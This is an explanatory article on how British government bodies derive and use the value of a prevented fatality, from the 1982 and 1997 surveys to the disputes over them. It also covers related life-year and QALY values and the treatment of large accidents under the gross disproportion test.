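# The value of a prevented fatality: how Britain prices safety, and what the price implies for catastrophic risk

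## What the value of a prevented fatality measures and who uses it

The value of a prevented fatality (VPF) is the sum of money that British government bodies count as a benefit when they expect a safety measure to prevent one death. It was about £2.4 million at 2023 prices. Officials use it in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a proposal's costs and benefits in pounds so that they can compare it with other uses of the same money. A highway authority that wants to rebuild a dangerous junction can easily price the concrete and the drivers' time. But the deaths that the new layout would prevent have no market price, and an appraisal that leaves them out counts preventing them as worth nothing. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guidance on appraisal, gives this reason for valuing risks to life.

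The value of a prevented fatality comes from surveys that asked people what they would pay for a small cut in their own chance of dying. American economists and agencies call the same concept the value of a statistical life (VSL), though they usually estimate it from other evidence and get higher figures.

### The definition and its algebra

*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives the standard example. A road improvement lowers the risk of dying in a road accident over the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so it prevents one expected death. These people would pay an average of £20 each for the improvement, or £2 million in total, so the VPF for that group is £2 million.

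Economists call the one expected death a statistical fatality. It is an average over all the possible outcomes. If the risks are independent of one another, there is about a 37% chance that the improvement saves nobody that year, about the same chance that it saves exactly one person, and about a 26% chance that it saves two or more. Nobody will ever learn who was saved. The expected number is the same whether or not the risks are independent. A measure that removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of all 100,000 people dying together would also prevent one statistical fatality and, by the same multiplication, it would also be worth £2 million.

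Economists also describe the £2 million in another way. Take what a person would pay for a small reduction in risk and divide it by the size of the reduction. The result is that person's marginal rate of substitution of wealth for risk of death, the rate at which they trade money against a very small change in risk. In the example it is £20 divided by 1/100,000, or £2 million. Let *mᵢ* be this rate for person *i*, in a group of *n* people who each gain a risk reduction of 1/*n*:

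> payment by person *i* = *mᵢ* × 1/*n*
>
> VPF = sum of all the payments = (*m₁* + *m₂* + … + *mₙ*) / *n* = the mean of *m*

So the total the group would pay to prevent one statistical fatality equals the average rate at which its members trade wealth against risk. No member needs to have £2 million or think about a sum that large.

All this assumes small changes in risk. The rate *m* is a slope at people's current level of risk, so it holds only near that level. Someone who would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk would have to pay £200,000 to remove a 1 in 10 risk at the same rate, and most people could not raise the money. The group therefore has to be large, so that 1/*n* is a small change in risk for each member. The reduction also has to be equal across the group, or at least unrelated to how much each member values safety. If the people who would pay most also gain most, the total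 comes out above the mean rate. Finally, the members have to decide what to pay without knowing whom the measure will save, because someone who knew that the next death would be their own might well offer everything they had.

### What the figure does not measure

The VPF measures the value of a change in risk for people who are still anonymous when officials make the decision. Most misreadings start from its common name, "the value of a life". HM Treasury states that "VPF is not the value of a life". The figure no longer applies once the person in danger is a known individual, such as a trapped miner or a missing sailor, and the Treasury rules out its use in emergencies and rescues.

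A VPF of £2 million also does not mean that anyone would accept £2 million to die. Many people would refuse any sum, but they can consistently do so while paying only £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. People constantly run risks of that size for a shorter journey or a cheaper car.

Courts award compensation to particular survivors after a death, while the VPF helps officials decide in advance how much to spend on preventing deaths among people in general. The law on reporting rail accidents expressly bars the parties from using the official value as a reference for compensation.

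The VPF also covers much more than lost earnings, since a pensioner who earns nothing would still pay to stay alive. Until 1988 the transport department valued road deaths chiefly by the output the victims would have produced. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that economists objected that people want safety mainly to avoid death and injury, and only incidentally to protect future production.

### The current value and its parts

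The official source of the figure is the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which contains the values the department requires for transport appraisal and was last updated in November 2026. The department also publishes the value of preventing collisions in the tables of its *Road safety statistics*. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* reprints the averages for Great Britain, which are in 2023 prices despite the title. It lists £2,411,659 for each person killed and £271,003 for each serious injury, so preventing one death is valued about the same as preventing nine serious injuries.

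The value combines human cost, lost output and medical costs. Transport Scotland defines human cost as the pain, grief and suffering of the casualty, relatives and friends, and the dead person's loss of enjoyment of life "over and above the consumption of goods and services". In the transport department's breakdown for 2012, human cost made up about 66% of the value per death, lost output 34%, and medical and ambulance costs less than 0.1%. If those shares still hold, the £2.41 million value at 2023 prices consists of roughly £1.58 million of human cost, £830,000 of lost output and £1,400 of medical cost.

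The human cost is only part of what people would pay for safety. People want to stay alive partly to go on consuming things, and the definition of human cost excludes the value they place on that consumption.

Official tables also give a breakdown for each fatal collision, which is easily confused with the one for each death. At 2023 prices, the collision figures are £1,770,228 for pain, grief and suffering, £897,022 for lost output and £8,840 for medical and ambulance costs. These add up to nearly £2.68 million, more than the value of one death, because a fatal collision can kill more than one person and often injures others.

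Every year the department raises the value in line with inflation and growth in real output per head. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe the underlying assumption as an income elasticity of one, meaning that when people become 1% richer, the amount they would pay for a given reduction in risk also rises by 1%. For example, a value of £2 million would rise to about £2.08 million (£2 million × 1.03 × 1.01) after a year with 3% inflation and 1% real growth per head. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2017 prices* gives the value as £1,897,129. Uprating added 27% over the next six years, so a VPF is of little use for comparison without its price year.

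The VPF is uprated every year, but it still rests on old survey answers. *Annexe 5* (2020), part of a government-published research project on the value of life years, traces the present VPF to a study from the 1990s and calls a new estimate arguably essential. If attitudes to risk have changed since then for reasons other than income, the yearly adjustment does not reflect the change.

### Life years and quality-adjusted life years

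The VPF counts each prevented death as one unit, whether the person had five years left or seventy. The value of a life year (VOLY) is instead the value of one extra year of life expectancy, added up over many people who each gain a little.

*Annexe 5* derives one from the other. A small cut in someone's risk of dying in the coming year raises their life expectancy by the size of the cut multiplied by the years they can expect to have left. Suppose that the 100,000 people in the road example have 40 years left on average. Each gains 40 × 1/100,000 of a year, which is about three and a half hours. Across the whole group the hours add up to 40 years, and the group pays £2 million for them:

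> VOLY = VPF / mean remaining life expectancy = £2,000,000 / 40 = £50,000

Discounting future years at 1.5% a year would reduce those 40 years to about 30 and raise the VOLY to about £67,000.

The £2 million VPF can be divided by 40 years because the same £20 payments buy both one statistical fatality prevented and 40 statistical years gained. *Annexe 5* rejects the shorter argument for the same formula, that a life is worth £2 million and contains 40 years. The VPF is not the price of one person's life, so the formula does not split such a price into yearly instalments.

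The £50,000 applies to a measure that lowers risk in the coming year only. Cleaner air also lowers risk in every later year, and people who care less about distant benefits should be willing to pay less for a year of life expectancy gained this way. In a model that *Annexe 5* reports, the VOLY of a 40-year-old falls to about 0.6 of the one-year figure for a constant reduction in risk in all future years, and to about 0.5 for a proportional one, which would reduce £50,000 to £30,000 or £25,000. But when researchers asked respondents to choose between these patterns of risk reduction, with the same total gain in life expectancy, the answers split roughly evenly.

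Asking people directly to value a life year also has problems. One British study asked what people would pay for an extra month of life expectancy, and their answers implied £27,630 for a year in normal health but only £7,280 for a year in poor health. *Annexe 5* gives the plausible explanation that respondents probably pictured a month added to the end of old age, whereas the real benefit is a lower chance of dying now.

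The choice between a VPF and a VOLY matters most when a measure protects people of a particular age. For example, the same money might prevent either three deaths among 80-year-olds, who have about 10 years left, or one death among 20-year-olds, who have about 60. The first option prevents more deaths, but the second saves about 60 years of life rather than 30.

| | Three deaths prevented at age 80 | One death prevented at age 20 |
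|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 30 | 60 |
| Benefit with a VPF of £2 million | £6 million | £2 million |
| Benefit with a VOLY of £50,000 | £1.5 million | £3 million |

With a constant VPF, the measure for the old is worth three times as much as the other measure, but with a constant VOLY it is worth only half as much. The two rules are incompatible because a constant VOLY implies a VPF that falls steadily with age. The survey evidence in *Annexe 5* fits neither rule. The rate at which people trade wealth against risk tends to rise through early adulthood, peak in middle age and then decline, but more slowly than remaining life expectancy. Given that pattern, a constant VOLY understates what 80-year-olds would pay for their own safety, and a constant VPF probably overstates it. The difference largely averages out for a road scheme that protects people of all ages, but not for a heatwave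 plan or a childhood vaccine.

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) weights each year of life by health. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. If the 40 years in the example have an average quality of 0.9, preventing one statistical fatality gains 36 QALYs, and a VPF of £2 million implies about £56,000 per QALY.

HM Treasury's 2026 Green Book defines the three measures in its passage on life and health but gives no pound values there. It refers readers to the TAG data book for the VPF and to separate health guidance for the QALY. The previous edition valued a QALY at £70,000 in 2020-21 prices, according to *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written parliamentary answer by the Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2025). He had been asked about the value of a life year but gave no separate VOLY.

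At £70,000 each, the 36 QALYs come to £2.52 million, or about £1.9 million with future years discounted at 1.5%. The transport department's figure lies between the two, so the official values for road deaths and for health are roughly compatible, though these numbers are rounded and their price years differ slightly.

Spending on medicines follows a much lower figure. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, raised its standard threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026. At that rate, the same 36 QALYs would justify between £900,000 and £1.26 million. The £70,000 figure estimates how much people value a year of good health, whereas the NICE threshold limits what a tax-funded health service will pay for one. Even so, the British state pays different prices for similar gains depending on which budget the money comes from. The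 Regulatory Policy Committee points out in *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) that NICE also accepts a higher price for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

A recent paper, *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements*, proposes estimating the VSL, the value of a life year and the value of a QALY together, from the same people's preferences over gains in life expectancy. This would at least make any inconsistency between the three easier to trace.

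### Who uses it

According to HM Treasury's web page for *The Green Book* (2013, updated 2026), government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the Treasury's guidance when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending, and should also use it to appraise regulations. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it too.

The Department for Transport uses the VPF the most. It applies the VPF to road and rail schemes that change the number of accidents, and also uses it in estimating the yearly cost of road accidents. *Valuation of road accidents and casualties* put the value of preventing every reported injury accident in Great Britain in 2012 at £10.6 billion, of which fatal accidents made up £3.1 billion. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the department explained that the VPF informs the economic part of a business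 case, which ministers weigh alongside the strategic, financial, commercial and management parts. The Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set level.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, needs a value when it assesses new rules for employers. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 of human cost and £570,000 of financial cost, which includes lost production, insurance, health care and legal costs. HSE builds this total from its own cost model, so its components do not match the transport department's line by line, and it advises analysts to test how far their conclusions depend on the number. Only £111,200 of the total, about a twentieth, falls on the employer, so a firm that counted only its own losses would miss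 nearly all of the benefit of preventing a death.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation deals with the same kind of valuation when the operator of a nuclear site argues that a further precaution would cost too much for the risk it removes. British safety law favours the precaution, because an operator may refuse it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

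## How the figure was derived, and the dispute over it

In the 1950s, British researchers put the cost of a road death at £2,000, the output the victim would have produced minus what they would have consumed. By this method, a pensioner's death could count as a gain to the country. From the 1960s, economists pressed for values based on what people would pay for safety instead.

### The 1982 survey

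The Department of Transport, as it then was, was cautious about asking people what they would pay for safety. Some members of the project's steering group doubted that the public could weigh money against tiny probabilities, so the department first funded a pilot study of 120 people in Newcastle. The results were encouraging, and in June and July 1982 the polling company NOP interviewed a national sample face to face. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that this produced 1,103 usable questionnaires.

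Two of the questions directly concerned the value of preventing a death. One described a coach journey abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of being killed. Someone else had already paid the standard fare, and respondents said how much extra they would pay for a safer coach that cut the risk by 4 or 7 in 100,000. The other offered a car safety feature that would cut the driver's yearly risk of death, initially 10 in 100,000, by 2 or 5 in 100,000. The researchers removed nine answers that they attributed to coding errors, then divided each remaining sum by the size of the risk reduction. The last column below shows the average payment, calculated by multiplying the mean by the risk reduction.

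| Risk reduction | Mean value per death (1982 prices) | Median value per death | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach, 4 in 100,000 | £1,600,000 | £1,240,000 | £64 |
| Coach, 7 in 100,000 | £1,390,000 | £720,000 | £97 |
| Car, 2 in 100,000 | £2,210,000 | £770,000 | £44 |
| Car, 5 in 100,000 | £1,210,000 | £500,000 | £61 |

The smaller risk reduction always gave a higher value than the larger one. If people traded money against risk at a steady rate, the two values would be about the same. The better car feature cut the risk by two and a half times as much as the other, but people offered only 37% more for it on average. Excluding zero answers, over a third of the sample offered exactly the same sum for both reductions in both questions.

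This insensitivity to the size of the benefit is a serious problem for the estimate. Someone who offers £50 for either car feature values a statistical fatality at £2.5 million according to one answer and £1 million according to the other. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the risk reduction the researcher chose. Economic theory allows payments to rise slightly more slowly than the benefit, because people feel the loss of each further pound more, but this effect should be tiny for sums of around £50. A larger sample would not average out the error, because it runs in the same direction for many people.

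Some respondents may simply have named a reasonable price for a safety gadget. Others struggled with the numbers. When asked to choose between cutting one risk from 2 to 1 in 100,000 and cutting another from 20 to 15 in 100,000, 47% chose the first, although the second removes five times as much risk.

Even the lowest value in the table was more than three times the department's existing figure of about £140,000 in 1982 prices, which was based on lost output. The survey was therefore fairly good evidence that the official figure was too low, though it did little to establish what the right number was.

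### The £500,000 compromise

The department accepted the principle of willingness to pay but could not agree on a figure, and in 1987 it asked one of its own economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the research. Dalvi started from the survey's medians, which came to around £800,000 with about £30,000 added for lost net output and other direct costs. He uprated this to £890,000 in 1985 prices, but his 1988 report recommended £500,000 in 1987 prices. Jones-Lee and Spackman note that the survey figure would have been close to £1 million in 1987 prices, so the recommendation was about half of what the medians implied.

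Doubts about the survey probably contributed, but Dalvi's main reason was the balance between safety and speed in the roads budget. Faster journeys and fewer accidents both count as benefits of a road scheme, so a higher value for preventing deaths favours schemes that improve safety over schemes that save time. Dalvi warned that £890,000 "would relatively downgrade the priority given to faster traffic movement". That may be a good reason to phase in a change, but it doesn't affect what people would pay for safety.

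The department adopted the £500,000 in 1988. In *New research results on the valuation of preventing fatal road accident casualties*, Chilton, Covey and colleagues describe it as a consensus figure, which yearly uprating had raised to £848,000 in 1996 prices.

### The chained method

Researchers repeatedly found that when they asked people directly about small risks, the amount people would pay depended little on the size of the risk reduction. In a 1991 survey on non-fatal injuries, people would pay on average about 20% more to cut the risk of an injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. Their answers also implied that preventing six injuries with full recovery within months was worth more than preventing one death. In pilot studies in 1995 and 1996, the researchers held group discussions before the interviews to give people time to think, but the insensitivity persisted.

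A second group in the 1991 survey had instead answered questions about medical treatments that might cure an injury or kill the patient, and they distinguished much better between mild and severe injuries. Carthy and colleagues, including Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and Susan Chilton, therefore stopped asking people to trade money directly against a small risk of death. They split the valuation into two easier questions and linked the answers, which is why the approach is called "chained". They interviewed 167 people in late 1997 and published the study in 1999.

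1. **A price for an injury.** Respondents read a card describing about two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, then gradual improvement and full recovery after 18 months. They stated the most they would pay for a certain and complete cure, and the least they would accept as compensation for suffering the injury. The rate at which a person trades money against a small risk of the injury should lie between these two sums. To locate it, the researchers assumed a utility function, a curve describing how an extra pound matters less as people become richer.
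2. **A gamble comparing the injury with death.** Respondents imagined that they would die without treatment and had to choose between two options. Treatment A would leave them with the injury on the card and carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Treatment B would restore normal health within days but carried a higher risk of death, *p*. Respondents sorted cards showing different risks until they found the *p* at which they could not choose between the treatments.
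3. **The multiplication.** The gamble shows how many times worse death is than the injury for that person. Multiplying this number by the injury's price gives the person's value for a small change in the risk of death.

The ratio follows from setting the expected losses from the two treatments equal. If *a* is the loss from the injury and *d* the loss from death, then:

> 0.999*a* + 0.001*d* = *p* × *d*
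>
> *d* / *a* = 0.999 / (*p* − 0.001)

In an example of the chain with invented numbers, a woman would pay £5,000 for the cure and would want £10,000 to put up with the injury. With a logarithmic utility function, her trade-off rate is 1.39 times her payment, or about £7,000. She would accept treatment B up to a risk of death of 11 in 1,000, so death is about 100 times as bad as the injury for her (0.999 / 0.010). Her value for the risk of death is therefore £7,000 × 100, or £700,000.

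If she had stopped at 6 in 1,000, the result would have been £1.4 million, and at 2 in 1,000 nearly £7 million. Few people can reliably distinguish between risks that small, even with a card in front of them, yet their answers change the result tenfold. For someone who refuses any risk above treatment A's 1 in 1,000, the result is infinite.

Sixteen respondents refused, so the researchers had to leave them out of the means. With the logarithmic utility function, the mean for the others was £2.98 million and the median £460,000. Two people accounted for much of that difference, one with a value above £235 million and the other above £15 million. Without them, the mean fell to £1.26 million. Other utility functions gave trimmed means between £0.92 million and £1.55 million.

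The researchers added £65,000 for net output and medical costs, which gave roughly £1.0 million to £1.6 million using the trimmed means and about £0.5 million using the medians. They advised the department that any figure between £0.75 million and £1.25 million, in 1997 prices, would fit the findings. The department chose the midpoint, £1 million, about 10% above the figure it was already using.

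The researchers chose that range by judgement, not by formula, as a compromise between the mean and the median. The VPF is by definition a mean, and the median ignores how strongly the more cautious half of the population values safety. But two respondents could more than double the mean, which made it an unsafe basis for policy too. The current £2.4 million is the midpoint of the range, uprated for inflation and growth.

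### Thomas's criticisms and the replies

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, has criticised the 1997 study in a series of papers with several co-authors. *What is the value of life?* (Thomas and Waddington, 2017) concludes that the official value has no basis in evidence.

They call the survey data sparse, and the University of Bristol's *Lessons from political opinion polls* makes the same criticism, comparing the sample with those polling companies use. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that the research team did all the interviews itself, so that it could answer questions about a difficult task, and that the budget was limited. Careful interviewing reduces misunderstanding but not the chance of drawing one or two extreme respondents. Several of the study's defenders have since more or less conceded that the data are sparse. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues,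 in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (2020), describe the sample as very small and note that only 135 of the 167 respondents remained in the final data set.

The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Carthy and colleagues had also asked about a milder injury, with two or three days in hospital and recovery within a few months. They could therefore price the main injury a second way, by starting from the price of the milder one and using a gamble between the two. If a person's preferences are consistent, both methods should give the same price. Thomas and Vaughan, in *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions* (2015), report that the two sets of prices were very different and barely correlated, and consider this enough to invalidate the method. The original researchers acknowledged "a definite and seemingly systematic divergence between direct and indirect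 estimates" in their *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2015).

Their defence is that every extra link in a chain compounds the errors, and that they based their recommendation on the shorter chain alone. That is true, and it matters because the longer chain gave means about eight times as large, or 60–70% larger with the fifteen highest values removed. But both chains assume that people's answers express one coherent set of preferences. The longer chain tested that assumption, and the answers did not fit it. The study can therefore support only a broad range, though this does not prove that £1 million was wrong or show whether it was too high or too low.

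Some newer evidence supports the method. *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2019) compared chained questions with direct ones. According to the scoping study, the chained questions gave more reliable values for adults. The results for children were inconclusive.

Thomas and Vaughan also object to the utility functions. From a particular function and a respondent's two sums for an injury, one can calculate how wealthy that person must be. Chilton and colleagues themselves called the implied wealth "ridiculously low", and the sample's average implied wealth differed between the two injuries. In a separate reply, Jones-Lee and Loomes questioned whether anyone should deduce wealth from such answers, and suggested that a function might hold only above some threshold, with another function below it. Thomas and Vaughan answer that joining two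 functions creates an unrealistic kink, at which people would suddenly start to value money.

They seem to be right about the kink, but the objection has a limited effect on the final figure. The function only picked a point between two sums the respondent had already stated, and the four functions gave trimmed means within a factor of two of each other. The objection is stronger for the roughly 30% of answers in which people would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would accept in compensation for suffering it. Standard functions cannot produce that pattern. Jones-Lee and Loomes discussed one that can, but it implies that people enjoy risk, which Thomas and Vaughan reasonably find implausible in decisions about safety. More likely, many of these respondents were unsure of both sums.

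Finally, Thomas and Waddington call the choice of the final value subjective and argue that the people whose answers the researchers rejected had given rational valuations. The researchers argued that the medians deserved some weight because a few very high values distorted the means. The critics are plainly right that the choice was subjective, since equally defensible ways of averaging the same interviews give anything from £0.4 million to £3 million. The exclusions also all lowered the mean, because they removed only people who were unusually unwilling to risk death. But accepting a valuation of £235 million would let one interview set national policy, and Thomas's objection offers no way to avoid this.

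### The J-value

Thomas's alternative, the J-value (J for "judgement"), uses no valuation survey. It treats a person's lifetime welfare as the product of life expectancy and the benefit from income, with each extra pound counting for less than the one before. A safety measure lengthens life expectancy but costs money, and the maximum justified cost is the one at which the loss of income cancels the benefit of longer life. J is the measure's actual cost divided by that maximum. A J of 0.5 means the measure costs half of what would be justified, and a J above 1 means it costs too much.

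In 2019 Thomas used this approach to argue that the official figure was far too low. The London Economic reported that his method would put the value at £8.59 million, while the official figure at the time was £1.8 million.

The Health and Safety Executive had already asked Michael Spackman to assess what the method could contribute to regulation, and this led to NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009). *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"* (Thomas and Jones, 2011) defended the method as a source of objective advice, but the regulator kept the VPF.

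"Objective" is too strong a word for the J-value. Average income and life expectancy are measurable, but the result also depends heavily on assumptions about how quickly extra income loses its value and exactly how people weigh income against length of life. The J-value also makes the benefit of preventing a death proportional to the life expectancy that would be lost, much as a constant value of a life year does, and the survey evidence on age does not support that rule. Even if all of Thomas's criticisms of the 1997 survey are correct, they do not make £8.59 million a better estimate.

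### Why American values are higher

The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. At that year's exchange rate this was about £10.6 million, more than four times the British figure.

American estimates come largely from wage data. Economists compare jobs that differ in their risk of death and try to hold everything else about the jobs and the workers constant. If workers earn an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* treats this approach and surveys as two ways to estimate the same willingness to pay, so in principle they should agree.

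British officials chose surveys in 1980 because they doubted wage data, for reasons that Jones-Lee and Spackman set out. Workers may not know the risks of their jobs, and union pressure rather than the market may determine their pay. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in many other ways that affect wages. Wage studies leave out pensioners and others outside paid work, who use the roads too. These are good reasons to distrust a wage-based figure, but not to conclude that it is too high. Strong unions in dangerous industries could inflate it, but if less cautious people tend to take dangerous jobs, that would lower it.

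Income explains part of the gap. American output per head was roughly two-thirds higher than British output in 2023, so if values rise in proportion to income, £2.4 million in Britain would correspond to about £4 million in America. Much of the rest probably comes from how British officials used their own surveys. The means from 1982 were between 2.4 and 4.4 times the £500,000 that the department adopted, even before allowing for five years of inflation. If the department had adopted the untrimmed mean from 1997 and uprated it as it did the official figure, the VPF would now be about £7 million. The gap therefore doesn't show that Americans care four times as much about their safety as the British do.

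### Attempts to replace the figure

The Health and Safety Executive and several other public bodies commissioned the scoping study, published in July 2020, to find out whether Britain needed new values and how to get them. Chilton and colleagues concluded that new values were needed. Existing estimates of the value of a life year varied too widely, from £216 to £230,113, to support a reliable figure, and Britain had no suitable data on people's actual behaviour. They recommended a new national survey that would derive the VPF, the value of a life year and the value of a quality-adjusted life year from the same respondents.

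The survey would use an improved chained method. Respondents would value injuries of several severities and could spread their payments over five or ten years, so that a tight budget did not limit their answers. Chilton and colleagues accept that chaining may magnify people's uncertainty and produce more extreme values, so they call for intensive piloting. They also report that recent chained studies of the quality-adjusted life year had to exclude fewer than 10% of responses as outliers. Several members of the team had worked on earlier British valuations, so it would help if researchers with no stake in the method ran some of the pilots.

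The pandemic delayed commissioning of the survey. By May 2024 the Department for Transport had told an MP, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that a cross-government group was "developing plans to take forward the recommendations". In an answer from the same period, also republished there, the Treasury said it continually reviews the VPF and updates it when new evidence becomes available.

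Others have suggested smaller repairs. Boris But (2021), in *Improving our Understanding of the Cost of Injuries on the Road*, points out that the method for estimating lost output dates from 1993. It assumes that a victim's earnings would have grown by 2% a year, which badly underestimates the prospects of a 16-year-old, and it discounts future earnings at 6%, although the Treasury now recommends 3.5%. Correcting these assumptions would noticeably change the value of preventing injuries, but would change the VPF much less. Most of the lost output in the official breakdown of a death is the victim's own consumption, which the department subtracts from the human cost and then adds back as part of lost output. Only output beyond that consumption adds to the total, and Jones-Lee and Spackman think it is close to zero.

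The Department for Transport (2025) has published research updating its values of travel time, the benefit that Dalvi wanted to protect in 1988. The main recent publication on safety is Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Valuing Global Safety* (2026), the first of three notes on choosing credible money values for judging safety measures around the world. It offers a framework for using such values, but the British figure still depends on the 167 interviews of 1997.

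## How British appraisal treats accidents and disasters that kill many people

The surveys behind the VPF asked people about their own risk of death, not about how many others would die in the same accident. Officials who apply the figure to a train crash or an explosion must therefore decide whether preventing one accident that kills 100 people is worth more than preventing 100 accidents that kill one person each. At £2.4 million per death, multiplication gives £240 million in both cases.

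### Whether large accidents deserve a higher value

In the 1990s the railway industry gave more weight to each death in a large accident. Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks and signals, used a value per prevented death almost three times the ordinary one for accidents that might kill many passengers. At that ratio, a planner choosing between two measures that cost the same should prevent one crash with 100 deaths rather than 250 separate deaths, and 150 more people would die as a result.

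Supporters of a premium for large accidents cite the public's reaction to them. A crash that kills 30 people leads the news for days and usually brings a public inquiry, while about 30 people die on British roads every week with little national coverage. If people dread large accidents more, they should be willing to pay more to avoid them, which would justify a higher VPF.

But British surveys have found little sign of this. *Scale and context effects in the valuation of transport safety*, a 1995 study for London Underground by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, separated the size of an accident from its setting. It found no case for a premium based on the number of people killed together, but it did find one of about 50% for deaths on the Underground compared with deaths on the road, because passengers have no control over the train and hold the operator responsible for their safety.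 *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, by Susan Chilton and colleagues in 2002, found that people valued preventing a rail death about the same as preventing a road death. A later study for the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's safety body, also found no support for a higher value in large accidents, though respondents gave less weight to people who died through their own reckless behaviour.

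These answers are better evidence of what people want from a safety budget than newspaper coverage is, because respondents had to weigh some deaths against others. But the questions were about accidents on the scale of a train crash, and people might answer differently about a disaster that destroyed a city.

The argument from disruption is stronger. In October 2000 a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield and killed four people. Railtrack did not know how many other rails had cracked, so it imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions, and trains ran late for months. The accident cost the company hundreds of millions of pounds, and it went into administration a year later. Four deaths would be valued at less than £10 million at the current VPF, so an appraisal limited to the deaths would have missed most of the damage. More people can also die if passengers lose trust in trains and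 switch to cars, which are more dangerous.

These are real costs, but multiplying the VPF is a poor way to count them. Hatfield caused far more disruption than many accidents with more victims, because it exposed a fault that might have existed anywhere on the network. An analyst can estimate the delays and the extra road deaths directly and add them to the benefits of prevention.

The main argument against a premium is that each death matters equally. A 1 in a million chance of dying is just as bad for a passenger whether the accident would kill only that passenger or 99 strangers as well. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that aversion to large accidents also conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose one worker faces a 20% risk of death and a colleague faces none. Giving each of them a 10% risk is fairer, and the expected number of deaths remains 0.2. But if the risks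 are independent, the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%. Anyone who always prefers the fairer arrangement must accept more accidents with several victims.

In the late 2000s the rail industry dropped the higher value and adopted the transport department's road VPF for all accidents, large and small. Given the surveys, this was reasonable, provided analysts count disruption separately.

In its 2001 policy statement, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepted a premium for the dread of cancer, valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the road figure. For large accidents, it set a limit on frequency instead. HSE regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. At that limit, an accident killing exactly 50 people represents an expected 0.01 deaths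 a year, which the VPF values at about £24,000. Plain cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify spending no more than that each year to remove a risk that HSE wants operators to reduce almost regardless of cost.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter still, expecting the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 at any nuclear site. HSE's limit, for accidents killing half as many people, is 20 times higher. Regulators' limits therefore still reflect a strong aversion to large accidents, even though the surveys gave them no reason to include it in the price.

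### Gross disproportion

Below these limits, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 still requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The employer argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse the precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The 1974 Act also requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

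Plain cost-benefit analysis rejects a precaution as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit. The legal test allows a precaution to be rejected only if its cost exceeds its benefit many times over, but neither Parliament nor the courts have said how many. HSE's guidance quotes multiples from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987, and the nuclear regulator's inspectors use the same multiples as a guide.

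| People at risk | Multiple of the benefit | Highest justified cost per statistical death, with a VPF of £2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £4.8 million |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £7.2 million |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £24 million |

For example, suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people living nearby. The plant will run for another 20 years, and a new shutdown system costing £1 million would remove the risk completely. Leaving out injuries, damage and discounting:

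> expected deaths prevented = 50 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.1
>
> benefit = 0.1 × £2.4 million = £240,000
>
> cost / benefit = £1,000,000 / £240,000 = 4.2

The system costs more than four times its benefit, so it fails a plain cost-benefit analysis. But the risk is half the level HSE considers intolerable, so a multiple close to 10 applies. The operator would have to spend up to £2.4 million, and therefore has to install the system. With a multiple of 3, the limit would be £720,000 and the operator could refuse. The outcome depends on the multiple, which is based on judgement and past practice rather than on any measurement of what the public wants.

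It is reasonable to tilt the test towards safety because the estimated chance of a rare explosion comes from models and a handful of past accidents, and may easily be ten times too low. The operator also profits from the plant while its neighbours bear the risk, whereas most of the taxpayers who fund a road improvement also use the roads.

On the other hand, spending £1 million to prevent 0.1 of a statistical death works out at £10 million per death prevented. The same money would save about four times as many people if it were spent on road schemes that prevent a death for every £2.4 million. This is a limited argument against the spending at the chemical plant, because a private company's money would not otherwise go to roads. It is a stronger argument when taxpayers pay for the precaution, as they do at Britain's old nuclear sites.

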